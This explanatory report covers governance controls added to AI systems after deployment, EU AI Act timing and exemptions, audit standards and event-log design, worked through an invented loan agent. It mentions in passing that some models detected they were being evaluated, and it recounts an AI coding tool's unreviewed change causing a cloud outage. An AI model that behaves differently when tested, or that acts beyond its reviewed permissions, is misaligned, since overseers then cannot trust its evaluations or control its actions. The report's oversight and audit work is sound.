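# Governance controls added to AI systems after deployment, and how they are audited

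## What these controls are and who is responsible for them

A post-deployment control is any measure that records, limits, reviews or discloses what an AI system does once it is in service. Examples include a log of the system's decisions, a rule that stops certain payments, and a requirement that a clerk approve a refusal before it goes out. Engineers plan some of these controls before launch and build them along with the system. Others are retrofitted controls, which someone conceives and adds after the system goes into service. By then the system has users, and people are reluctant to switch it off. Anyone who relies on a retrofitted control needs to know what it can still catch or stop, and how an outsider would check that it does.

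In the example used here, an invented lender puts a loan agent into service on 1 January 2026. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The agent handles 50,000 applications a month. For the first six months the lender stores only the agent's final decisions, so about 300,000 applications have no other record. On 1 July 2026 the lender adds an event log, a rule that holds 1,000 borderline refusals a month for a person to review, and a statement of reasons for applicants it refuses.

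A written policy needs a mechanism to enforce it. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, gives the example of a policy restricting access to protected data, which takes effect only when software checks the agent's identity and permissions at each request. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance standard while its agent still runs without meaningful controls. He proposes rewriting every requirement to specify the actor, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to be kept, and who is accountable. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" then becomes a check on the vendor's number before the agent creates an order, with a signed trace of the decision and the procurement department as owner. *AI-GRACE* also requires specifying what happens when a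 control fails. The invented lender, for example, should decide in advance whether borderline refusals wait or go out if its hold rule crashes.

### Deployment, and who controls which part

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines the post-deployment period as beginning when a system enters at least partial operation. A pilot with real customers therefore counts as post-deployment.

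A developer deploys a model by letting others use it, for instance through a programming interface. A product built on the model is deployed separately. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and turns it into a recruiting tool. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The model is unchanged, but because it is now used to sort job applicants, EU law imposes duties that did not apply to the chat system.

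*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back so that the agent can plan again. The scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. Deploying an agent also means granting it permissions, and the same model poses a different risk when it can change a database than when it can only read it. The harness matters most for controls added after deployment, because whoever runs it can add an approval step without changing the model.

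Few organisations hold all of these parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One of its case studies is HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, while businesses cannot inspect the underlying model. A lender building an agent this way can log what it sends to the model and what comes back, and it can block an action in its own software. But it may have no say when the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, which Schnurr lists among the changes that are hard to classify in law. An organisation has even less control when its agents deal with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues point out that it then depends on shared rules, and that on the open internet there may be no common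 rules.

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, and a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority. A lender that builds an agent for its own use is both, but if it buys a finished agent, it is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations, so anyone who changes a running system should find out early whether this applies to the change.

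These controls do not move responsibility onto the software. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that a model has no career or professional standing to lose, so the consequences of its errors fall on the people and institutions around it. He concludes that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. On that view, using the model to check its own refusals would give the invented lender little independent review.

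### What the controls do

Four functions cover most of the measures in use.

| Function | Usual form | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Event log: an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced. Transcript: the stored text of one model run, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls, and sometimes the model's written reasoning | The event log of July 2026 |
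| Prevent | Runtime rule: a rule that software applies while the system runs, and that allows, blocks, holds or reroutes an action | The rule that holds 1,000 borderline refusals a month |
| Review | Human checkpoint: a point at which a person must approve, or may reverse, what the system proposes or has done | The person who decides the held cases |
| Disclose | Transparency feature: a notice, label, explanation or report for users, affected people or outsiders | The statement of reasons |

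The functions depend on one another. The lender's rule stops a doubtful refusal from being sent, but only the reviewer can change it to an approval. If the reviewer confirms every refusal without checking it, the rule still works as designed but doesn't help the applicant. All the other functions rely on records, which is why Reid and colleagues class logging and identity as foundational controls, separate from those that prevent a failure or limit its damage.

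Some products already on sale offer more controls than others. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and 10 showed detailed traces of their actions. For 12, the researchers found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. The counts come from public documents and correspondence with developers, so some products may have controls that their makers do not describe. Customers deciding which controls to add lack the same information.

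### Stopping an act and finding it afterwards

Financial auditors have long sorted controls by timing. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) issues for federal managers, defines a preventive control as one meant to avoid an unwanted event, and a detective control as one meant to discover the event after it occurs and correct it in time. The value of detection therefore depends on how fast somebody acts on it. GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, and to make detection stronger and quicker where prevention would work better but they cannot implement it. GAO expects such situations to be rare, but they are probably less rare with an AI system already in service, where the owner may be unable to change the model and reluctant to interrupt the business.

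At the invented lender, the hold is preventive because the refusal is not sent until a person has seen it. The event log is at most detective, because it can reveal a problem only if someone reads it. If staff read it a month later, the applicant may already have lost the purchase the loan was for.

Some aims are hard to turn into rules that software can enforce before an action. Koch would enforce a requirement at runtime only when software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is definite enough to apply mechanically, the interruption is tolerable and later review would come too late. A requirement that a person approve purchases above €5,000 easily meets these conditions. Koch assigns the requirement that supplier rankings be fair, which doesn't meet them, to design, periodic audit and human review of exceptions. Similarly, in lending, software can hold every refusal that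 meets a stated definition of "borderline", but it cannot apply the rule "refuse fairly".

A preventive guardrail that inspects an agent's text or tool calls may also miss a forbidden action, so *AI-GRACE* recommends enforcing the important prohibitions, where feasible, by means that do not depend on the agent's interpretation. For example, an agent without the credentials to release money cannot release it, whatever text it has read. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar position from data protection law, where privacy by design calls for building safeguards into the architecture from the start. It argues that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough and that technical limits must restrict what the agent can do. It also notes that methods for correcting an autonomous system's unwanted behaviour are still being researched, which weakens any plan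 that relies on detection alone.

### Why controls arrive late

Sometimes an incident exposes a missing control. In December 2025, a service was interrupted after an engineer at Amazon's cloud division used Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the engineer did not need a second person's approval for the change, though this was normal practice. Amazon attributes the event to misconfigured access controls, which it says can cause trouble with any developer tool, and has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The two accounts differ on how much the AI was to blame, but they agree on the remedy, an ordinary practice that engineers already knew.

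New capabilities have the same effect, even without an accident. ChatGPT and Perplexity both launched in 2022 as question-answering products, and Staufer and colleagues record that both later gained agent features. A filter built to catch offensive answers does not check the orders a product places. Schnurr argues that once a general assistant can plan and use tools inside a company's systems, it may contribute to high-risk activities it was never deployed for.

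Legislation can also apply to systems that are already running. The AI Act phases in its duties over time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, after many of the systems concerned had launched. A separate article of the Act covers systems already on the market, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces that article as amended.

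Systems can also lack controls because they began as pilots and were never formally launched. Under the AI Act, temporary testing in real-world conditions does not count as putting a system into service if it meets certain conditions. A team running a short trial may reasonably skip the full log and the review desk. If the trial works and continues, the organisation has a permanent system with only a trial's controls, and no launch date at which someone would have asked about the missing ones.

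### Audit, evaluation and monitoring

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, carried out by someone independent of the work being examined. People who use the word loosely most often drop the requirement of independence. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" would be a better term when a product team examines its own system.

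Model evaluation usually means testing a model's capabilities and risks under controlled conditions before release. Rao and colleagues explain that this cannot establish how a system will behave after deployment, because the same input can produce different outputs, real users do things that testers did not try, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. The model is also only part of the product. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 systems they studied.

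Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system in service, whether continuous or occasional. The operator's own staff can do it, and it doesn't require a pass mark. At the invented lender, running the model on a set of old applications is evaluation, while charting refusal rates each week is monitoring. The work becomes an audit when an independent person checks cases drawn from July to September against a criterion such as "a person decides every borderline refusal before it goes out".

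That auditor has to assess design effectiveness, which is whether the hold would achieve its purpose if it worked as described, separately from operating effectiveness, which is whether it did work as described throughout the period. A further measure is coverage, the share of relevant cases that pass through the control. The lender's relevant cases are the borderline refusals, so its coverage is the share of those that were held, not the share of all applications (1,000 of 50,000 a month, or 2%). Coverage can't be calculated from the number of refusals the rule caught, because that doesn't show how many it missed.

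### Retrofitted, designed in, or planned for later

The lender's hold is a retrofitted control because the lender thought of it after launch. If the invented lender had identified wrongful borderline refusals as a risk in 2025, specified the hold in response, and built and tested it with the agent before January, the same rule would be a designed-in control. The code could be identical, but the designed-in version would have been planned and tested before launch and would have applied to the six months of refusals that the retrofitted version missed.

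Planned changes are also made after launch, but the maker sets out their content and limits and has them assessed in advance. The model comes from US medical device regulation. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit such a plan along with the device. According to the summary in the Federal Register notice (2024), the plan should describe the intended modifications and how they will be developed, validated and implemented. EU law makes a related distinction by defining a substantial modification partly as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

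Advance planning also has limits. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the threshold for its warnings on the ward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allowed, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. The ward system now receives scores calibrated differently from the ones used to validate it, so its warnings may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

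## Which controls the law requires before launch and which may come later

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build or at least specify most of the system's controls before it goes into service. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. The list includes deciding whether a private person is creditworthy, so the hypothetical lender's agent is high-risk. In this example, the lender built the agent for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer.

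These duties do not apply yet, and a system already running when they take effect may never have to meet them. The lender's hold on borderline refusals can therefore go from voluntary to compulsory without any change to its code.

### What a provider must have ready at launch

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of Article 9, which governs risk management. The provider must use design and development to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training. The article doesn't number these as steps, but it in effect puts design first by reserving control measures for risks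 that design cannot eliminate.

Suppose the invented lender's agent wrongly refuses self-employed applicants because it misreads irregular income. Under Article 9, the lender should first try to correct how the agent reads income. It should then address the remaining errors by holding doubtful refusals for a person to review, and add guidance warning reviewers about irregular income. In July 2026 the lender introduced the hold without first trying to correct the agent, which it could do because the duty did not yet apply.

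The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and it allows some remaining risk if it is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which prevents it from choosing a threshold to fit the results. For a loan agent, a threshold might be that an experienced loan officer would reverse no more than one refusal in a hundred.

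Article 14(3) sets similar timing for human oversight. A provider can build a measure into the system before launch, when technically feasible, such as a queue that holds a refusal until a person releases it. It can also leave a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as assigning trained loan officers to the queue. The provider may use either type or both, but it must identify every measure before launch. If a bank bought the agent and its staff thought up a review step six months later, the provider could not count that step towards its own duty, even if it was useful.

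Other requirements also divide into a part due at launch and a part that can follow.

| Requirement | Ready before launch | May follow |
|---|---|---|
| Risk measures (Article 9) | Measures against identified risks, tested against thresholds set in advance | Measures against risks that only use reveals |
| Records (Article 12) | The technical ability to log events automatically | The logs themselves |
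| Human oversight (Article 14) | Built-in measures in place, and measures for the deployer identified | The deployer's arrangements for carrying out its part, once it has the system |
| Documents (Articles 11 and 13) | Technical documentation and instructions for use | Updates |

The Act also requires providers to collect and review experience with the system in use to find out whether it needs corrective or preventive action. Article 9 requires them to evaluate any new risks that this monitoring reveals. Providers may lawfully retrofit controls in response, but this doesn't excuse launching without a control that was required by then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template.

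### The dates, and the exemption for older systems

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, including the loan agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. In its amending regulation, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the Parliament both rejected this proposal and chose fixed dates. Providers will therefore have to comply from those dates even if some standards are still missing.

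Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before its application date, unless its design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers both providers and deployers, because it applies to "operators", a term that includes both. The Act's outright prohibitions and data protection law still apply.

The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so it also covers copies sold later. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool by 1 December 2027 may keep selling the tool to new customers as long as its design stays the same. A competitor that launches a similar tool on 2 December must carry out the full conformity assessment.

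Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The main objection to Article 111(2) is that it exempts old systems from the rules, since private operators have no deadline for bringing them into compliance. An applicant refused by an exempt agent in 2031 needs protection as much as one refused by a newer agent. The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, even if it has faults. The postponement widened the exemption, because every Annex III system launched in the sixteen months between the old date and the new one now counts as an older system.

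The European Commission's *Recital 177* page sets out the legislators' reasons for the exemption: legal certainty, time for operators to adapt, and uninterrupted use of systems people already rely on. A strict rule might also force a provider to withdraw a working product while it rebuilt the evidence, since it can't go back and test the system before launch. But the 2030 deadline weakens this practical argument, because operators can meet it only if old systems can be brought into line within a few years. The recital gives public accountability as the reason for treating public authorities more strictly, which doesn't explain why private lenders should have no deadline.

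The exemption matters more for systems that rarely change. An agent built on a commercial language model may soon lose it, because suppliers often replace their models. A bank that fitted a credit-scoring model in 2024 and leaves it unchanged could remain exempt for a decade. The objection is strongest for stable systems of this kind.

### When a change brings the full duties

Under the Act, a high-risk system that has been through a conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The test is different for exempt older systems, which lose their exemption after a "significant change" in their design.

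A change counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of one that may affect compliance.

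Article 111(2) contains no exclusion for planned changes. However, Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, although a recital cannot override them. The equivalence is hard to apply here because an exempt system will usually never have had a conformity assessment under the Act in which its provider could have planned the change. If the invented lender had written in 2025 that it would replace its model every two years, that internal plan would not obviously help it. Schnurr finds a similar difficulty with general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an assessed baseline to compare a change against. The cautious course for an older system is to assume that any significant design change ends the exemption, even if it was planned.

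Article 111(2) mentions only changes in design, while Recital 177 also includes changes of intended purpose. If the lender started using the same agent, unaltered, to shortlist job applicants, the exemption might still apply under the article's wording but not under the recital's.

Adding a control can count as a modification. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risks, including changes to filters, safety thresholds and human oversight as well as to the model. The Act's definition depends on whether a change affects compliance and does not specify whether the effect must be good or bad. Read literally, it could require a new assessment even when the owner's change made the system safer.

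The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general guide to EU product rules, supports a more sensible reading. As Schnurr summarises it, a change is substantial when it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. On that test, adding a rule that only delays doubtful refusals would rarely be a substantial change. Adding an event log might need more thought, because it creates a new store of applicants' financial data that somebody could steal. Schnurr recommends the method in the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. That method includes asking whether an update opens new ways to attack the product.

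Changing a setting can matter as much as adding a feature. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer's HR department adjusts the scoring weights in a purchased hiring tool and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings screen. This may change the tool's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The invented lender could similarly narrow its definition of "borderline" so that the hold applies to 300 refusals a month instead of 1,000. An auditor who looked only at software releases would miss this change.

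Firmer answers depend on guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later documents. Guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Even final guidelines will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

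### Changes planned before launch, in the EU and the United States

After a system's conformity assessment, its provider can avoid some later assessments by planning ahead. Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in service are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. The instructions for use must also list these changes for the deployer. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create risks that nobody examined.

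Providers can choose how much to assess at the start. Schnurr discusses a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether the replacement counts as substantial depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it. A broad first assessment costs more but can cover later versions, which the vendor, or a customer who makes the change, would otherwise have to assess afterwards.

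The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans for medical devices use the same idea and also set out the benefits and risks of the intended changes. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with it without a new marketing submission. Under FDA guidance, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, so a plan to "improve the model as needed" would be too vague.

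The systems differ most in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit system does the conformity assessment itself, and no outside body has to approve the result. If the invented lender had planned a model replacement in such an assessment, it would have written the plan, judged it adequate and later decided whether the new model fell within it. An auditor would have good reason to check how specific the plan was and whether it was written before the decision to replace the model.

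Neither system helps with a control that nobody had thought of at launch, such as the lender's hold.

### The loan agent from 2026 to 2028

The invented agent entered service on 1 January 2026, nearly two years before the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. When the lender added the log, hold and statement of reasons on 1 July 2026, the Act's high-risk rules did not require any of them. On 2 December 2027 the agent becomes exempt as an older system, and the lender may leave it as it is. The additions do not end this exemption, because only changes made on or after that date count.

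In March 2028 the lender replaces the agent's model. This is probably a significant change in design. The model makes the decisions, so a new one may refuse different people and make different mistakes, and no conformity assessment has covered the switch. The lender could argue that the new model is a minor update that behaves almost identically, but would need test results to show this. Without guidance to the contrary, the lender should plan on losing the exemption.

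In that case the whole agent, including the parts the lender did not change, has to meet the high-risk requirements before the new version goes into service. The lender must identify the agent's risks, reduce them by design where it can, choose oversight measures, test the result, write the technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. The lender may keep the hold from July 2026, but it must show what risk the hold addresses and that the hold works with the new model. A definition of "borderline" tuned to the old model's scores may pick out the wrong cases when the new model scores applicants differently.

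The retrofitted controls help with this work. From July 2026 through February 2028, the log covers about a million applications, and reviewers decide about 20,000 held refusals. If they reversed 3,000 of those refusals, or 15%, the lender should, under Article 9, look for the cause in the agent before hiring more reviewers. The lender can also test the new model on real cases from the log, though it has none from the first half of 2026, before the log was added.

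If the lender replaced the model in November 2027, before the cutoff date, the agent would stay exempt with its new model. If it kept the old model, the exemption would continue with no end date. A public student-loan agency running the same agent would have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not it replaced the model. If the lender had bought the agent and the vendor replaced the model, the vendor would have the provider's duties.

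The 2028 assessment also gives the lender its first baseline for planning later changes. If it expects another model in 2030, it can define in that assessment what kind of replacement it foresees, which tests the new model must pass and which results would rule it out. The lender would then have a good argument that a replacement within those limits is not a substantial modification.

### Standards that ask for evidence from the design stage

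A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Harmonised standards are voluntary European standards written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the high-risk standards. By 21 October 2026 only one had become a harmonised standard, and the others were still in development.

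That standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. A quality management system is the set of procedures an organisation uses to control its own work. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the start of its status as a harmonised standard. The standard covers the whole life cycle of an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as translating legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

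EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for design, for controlling and verifying the design, and for testing before, during and after development. A provider that relies on the standard should therefore be able to produce records from the design stage. The presumption of conformity covers only quality management, so the provider must separately show that a particular agent meets Article 9 on risk and Article 14 on oversight, and it cannot yet rely on harmonised standards for either. Banks and other financial institutions that comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law satisfy most of Article 17's duty to have a quality management system, but not the parts on risk management, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents.

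ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system in organisations that develop or use AI. Independent bodies can certify an organisation against it. Its annex of controls includes specifying requirements for an AI system, documenting its design and development, verifying and validating it, and assessing its impact on people. An organisation may omit controls it considers unnecessary if it justifies the omission in writing. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate gives no presumption that a system complies with the Act.

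An organisation can adopt either standard long after its systems went into service. If the invented lender obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2027, the certificate would show that the lender now manages its AI in an orderly way, but not that anyone considered wrongful refusals before January 2026. To establish that, an auditor needs a risk assessment, a specification or test results from 2025, with reliable evidence of when the lender produced them.

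## Adding an event log to a running system

Engineers who add an event log to a running system must first find out where the system acts, because by then other people have usually connected it to things its designers never planned for. When the log is designed along with the system, engineers can put recording code wherever the system acts.

### Finding every route

Engineers at the invented lender would begin by listing every way the loan agent affects anything outside itself. The obvious ways are through its tools, which request reports from a credit bureau, write decisions into the loan database and send letters. Other routes are easy to forget. Brokers may submit applications in a nightly batch, which an older program sends straight to the model. Staff may rerun an application by hand after correcting a typing error. When the usual model is unavailable, a fallback may send requests to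 a different one.

Design documents won't include routes that people added after launch, so the engineers should also work backwards from the agent's effects. They can list every credential the agent holds, then ask whoever runs the loan database and the mail server which accounts made changes in the past month. If nobody can match an account to a known route, the list of routes is probably incomplete.

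Suppose brokers send 4,000 of the 50,000 monthly applications, and the new log records only the 46,000 that arrive through the website. Its coverage is then 92%. The missing 8% all come from people who use brokers, who may have unusual incomes or have been refused elsewhere. The log could therefore give a misleadingly low refusal rate even if every entry in it were correct.

### Where to record

There are four usual places to record events. The application is the lender's own program, which receives the forms and runs the agent. A model gateway forwards every request to the model and returns the reply. The tool interface carries out the agent's tool requests. The model's supplier may also keep records on its own servers.

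| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Application number, results of the hold rule, reviewers' decisions | Runs that other programs start, and text that a software library adds before calling the model |
| Model gateway | Full inputs and outputs, and the model version that the supplier reports | Whether a requested action took place, what a person decided, and calls that bypass the gateway |
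| Tool interface | Actions attempted, the credentials used, and the replies or errors | Why the agent acted, and actions that don't go through this interface |
| Supplier's side | Every request made under the lender's account, including those that bypass the gateway | The lender's own tools and reviewers, and anything the supplier deletes or won't share |

A gateway is often the quickest to add, since engineers may only have to change the address the system sends its requests to. But a gateway record can mislead anyone who treats a model's output as an action. If the model asks for a credit report and the bureau's server fails to answer, the gateway records a normal request, and only the tool interface records the error. Neither record shows whether a person approved a refusal before the letter went out, which is the main thing an auditor of the lender's hold will want to know. The lender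 therefore needs to record events at the application and the tool interface, and to add the gateway if it wants to examine what the model received and wrote.

Supplier records are a useful cross-check but a poor main source, because the supplier decides how long to keep them and the lender may have no right to see them.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, allows the logging component to be either part of the AI system or an outside service connected to it. The draft also warns that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down, which matters more when customers are already using it. The lender could reduce the risk of a slowdown by writing log entries in the background, so that no applicant waits for them, and by starting with a small share of applications. With background writing, though, a crash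 can destroy entries that haven't been stored yet, and those may be the ones that explain the crash.

### Choosing the events

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 makes risk the basis for deciding which events to detect and which to log. For the lender, a practical way to apply this is to write down the questions that an applicant, a manager or an auditor might ask about a refusal, and then check that the log could answer each one. This hypothetical set has twelve events for each application:

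| Event | Recorded at | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application received | Application | Application number, how it arrived, reference to the form |
| 2. Run started | Application | Versions of the instructions, settings and hold rule; the agent's permissions |
| 3. Model plans its work | Gateway | Input, output, model version |
| 4–5. Credit report requested and received | Tool interface | Request, reply or error |
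| 6–7. Income calculation requested and returned | Tool interface | Figures sent, result |
| 8. Model proposes a decision | Gateway | Input, output, model version |
| 9. Hold rule applied | Application | Score, and whether the rule held the case |
| 10. Human decision, or a note that the case needed none | Application | Reviewer, what the screen displayed, decision, reason |
| 11. Decision written to the loan database | Tool interface | Old and new values |
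| 12. Letter sent | Tool interface | Text and time |

The tenth event needs an entry even when no person was involved. Without that entry, an auditor who finds no human decision can't tell whether the case needed no review or the reviewer's entry failed to save.

Storage cost is a weak reason to leave detail out of the log. Twelve events for each of 50,000 applications a month make 600,000 entries. At 2 kilobytes each, they take up 1.2 gigabytes a month, and five years of them would fit on an ordinary laptop at 72 gigabytes. Storing the full text of every model call would take much more space, because an agent typically resends its whole working text each time. If that text averaged 120 kilobytes and the agent made six calls per application, it would take up 36 gigabytes a month. The lender can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and putting a reference to it in the entries.

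According to CEN-CENELEC's draft, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and what is relevant changes as users and conditions change. A log added after deployment has an advantage in this respect. In July 2026 the lender's engineers can consult six months of complaints and breakdowns that a team designing a log in 2025 would have had to predict.

### Linking the events

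Twelve entries are of little use if nobody can tell that they belong to the same application. Software engineers solve this with tracing. The program that starts a piece of work gives it an identifier, and every component that handles the work copies the identifier into its own records. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting such data. Each unit of work, such as one model call, is a "span" with a start, an end and a reference to the span that caused it. The spans form a tree, so an investigator can trace a wrong letter back to the credit report behind it.

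Each run needs its own identifier in addition to the application number. If staff correct an applicant's income and rerun the case, the log will hold two sets of events under one application number, and an investigator could match the first run's credit report with the second run's decision. Timestamps don't solve this problem, because two computers whose clocks differ by a second can record a reply as earlier than the request for it. The ISO/IEC draft calls for organisations to justify the accuracy of their timestamps and, where feasible, to keep entries in the order the events occurred.

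Links are most likely to break where an agent uses another organisation's software. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. A July 2026 release lets a company use its existing identity system to control which agents may connect to which systems. But a record that the loan agent had permission to use the credit bureau's server doesn't show what it requested on 14 August, or for which applicant. Until MCP covers tracing and logging, the lender has to send its run identifier with each request and get the other organisation to agree, preferably in the contract, to store it.

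### What each entry must pin down

Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name and later switch that name to a newer version. If the log records only the name the lender requested, it might not show a change that altered thousands of decisions. Each entry should therefore include the exact version the supplier returns with its reply, if it returns one.

The lender should also keep every version of the agent's instructions and of settings such as the definition of "borderline", and record which version each run used. If someone narrowed the definition, these entries would date the change to the minute.

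Permissions are harder to record, because an agent often acts on authority that has been delegated several times. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which uses a tool that calls a third agent. Existing access systems typically record only the latest member of this chain. A log built on them would show that a tool account changed a loan record, but not who started the work. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain, with each step holding no more authority than the one before. The loan agent's chain may have only two links, but for the rerun by a member of staff, an auditor needs to know that a person started it and who that person was.

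The log entry for a human decision needs to include when the reviewer opened the case and what the screen displayed, as well as the reviewer's name and the time of the decision. An auditor can then tell a considered confirmation from a click made four seconds after the case was opened.

### What Article 12 and the draft standards require

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The records must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to helping the provider monitor it after sale, and to helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act specifies the minimum information to log only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against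 a database. These must be able to log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

The law gives no such list for credit systems, so the provider chooses which events to log. That is sensible for a law covering everything from exam marking to border control, but it makes a poor log hard to challenge. A provider could record little more than start times and error codes and argue that these were the relevant events. The log must cover more than individual decisions, though, because the reference to substantial modification makes changes to the model or its settings relevant too. The article doesn't specify any protection against tampering.

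Two draft standards would supply much of this detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, follows the article closely. One clause covers identifying and continually reassessing the events to log, and another covers storage, retention, protection and privacy. The draft groups events by the article's purposes, with a separate heading for events that indicate a potential substantial modification, and adds rules for remote biometric identification. Its last clause covers the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

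ISO/IEC 24970 is the more technical of the two, and prEN 18229-1 incorporates parts of it by reference. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 begins with general requirements and a clause on design, then sorts the triggers for logging into three groups. The first, operation, includes software errors and unusual inputs, such as a monthly income with two extra zeros. The second, automated monitoring, includes signs of bias and gradual changes in the model's performance. The third, human oversight, includes cases where a reviewer reverses a refusal. Further clauses cover what information to log and how to store the logs, and an annex gives a sample data structure. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the clause on information as requiring the log to record an error through to its end, including retries, fallbacks, notices to users and recovery.

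The draft's documentation requirements would do the most to prevent a log kept only for show. An organisation must explain and justify how it decides which events are relevant and which to log, and any limits it sets for storage or privacy reasons. An auditor could then ask the lender why it left out broker applications and expect a written answer.

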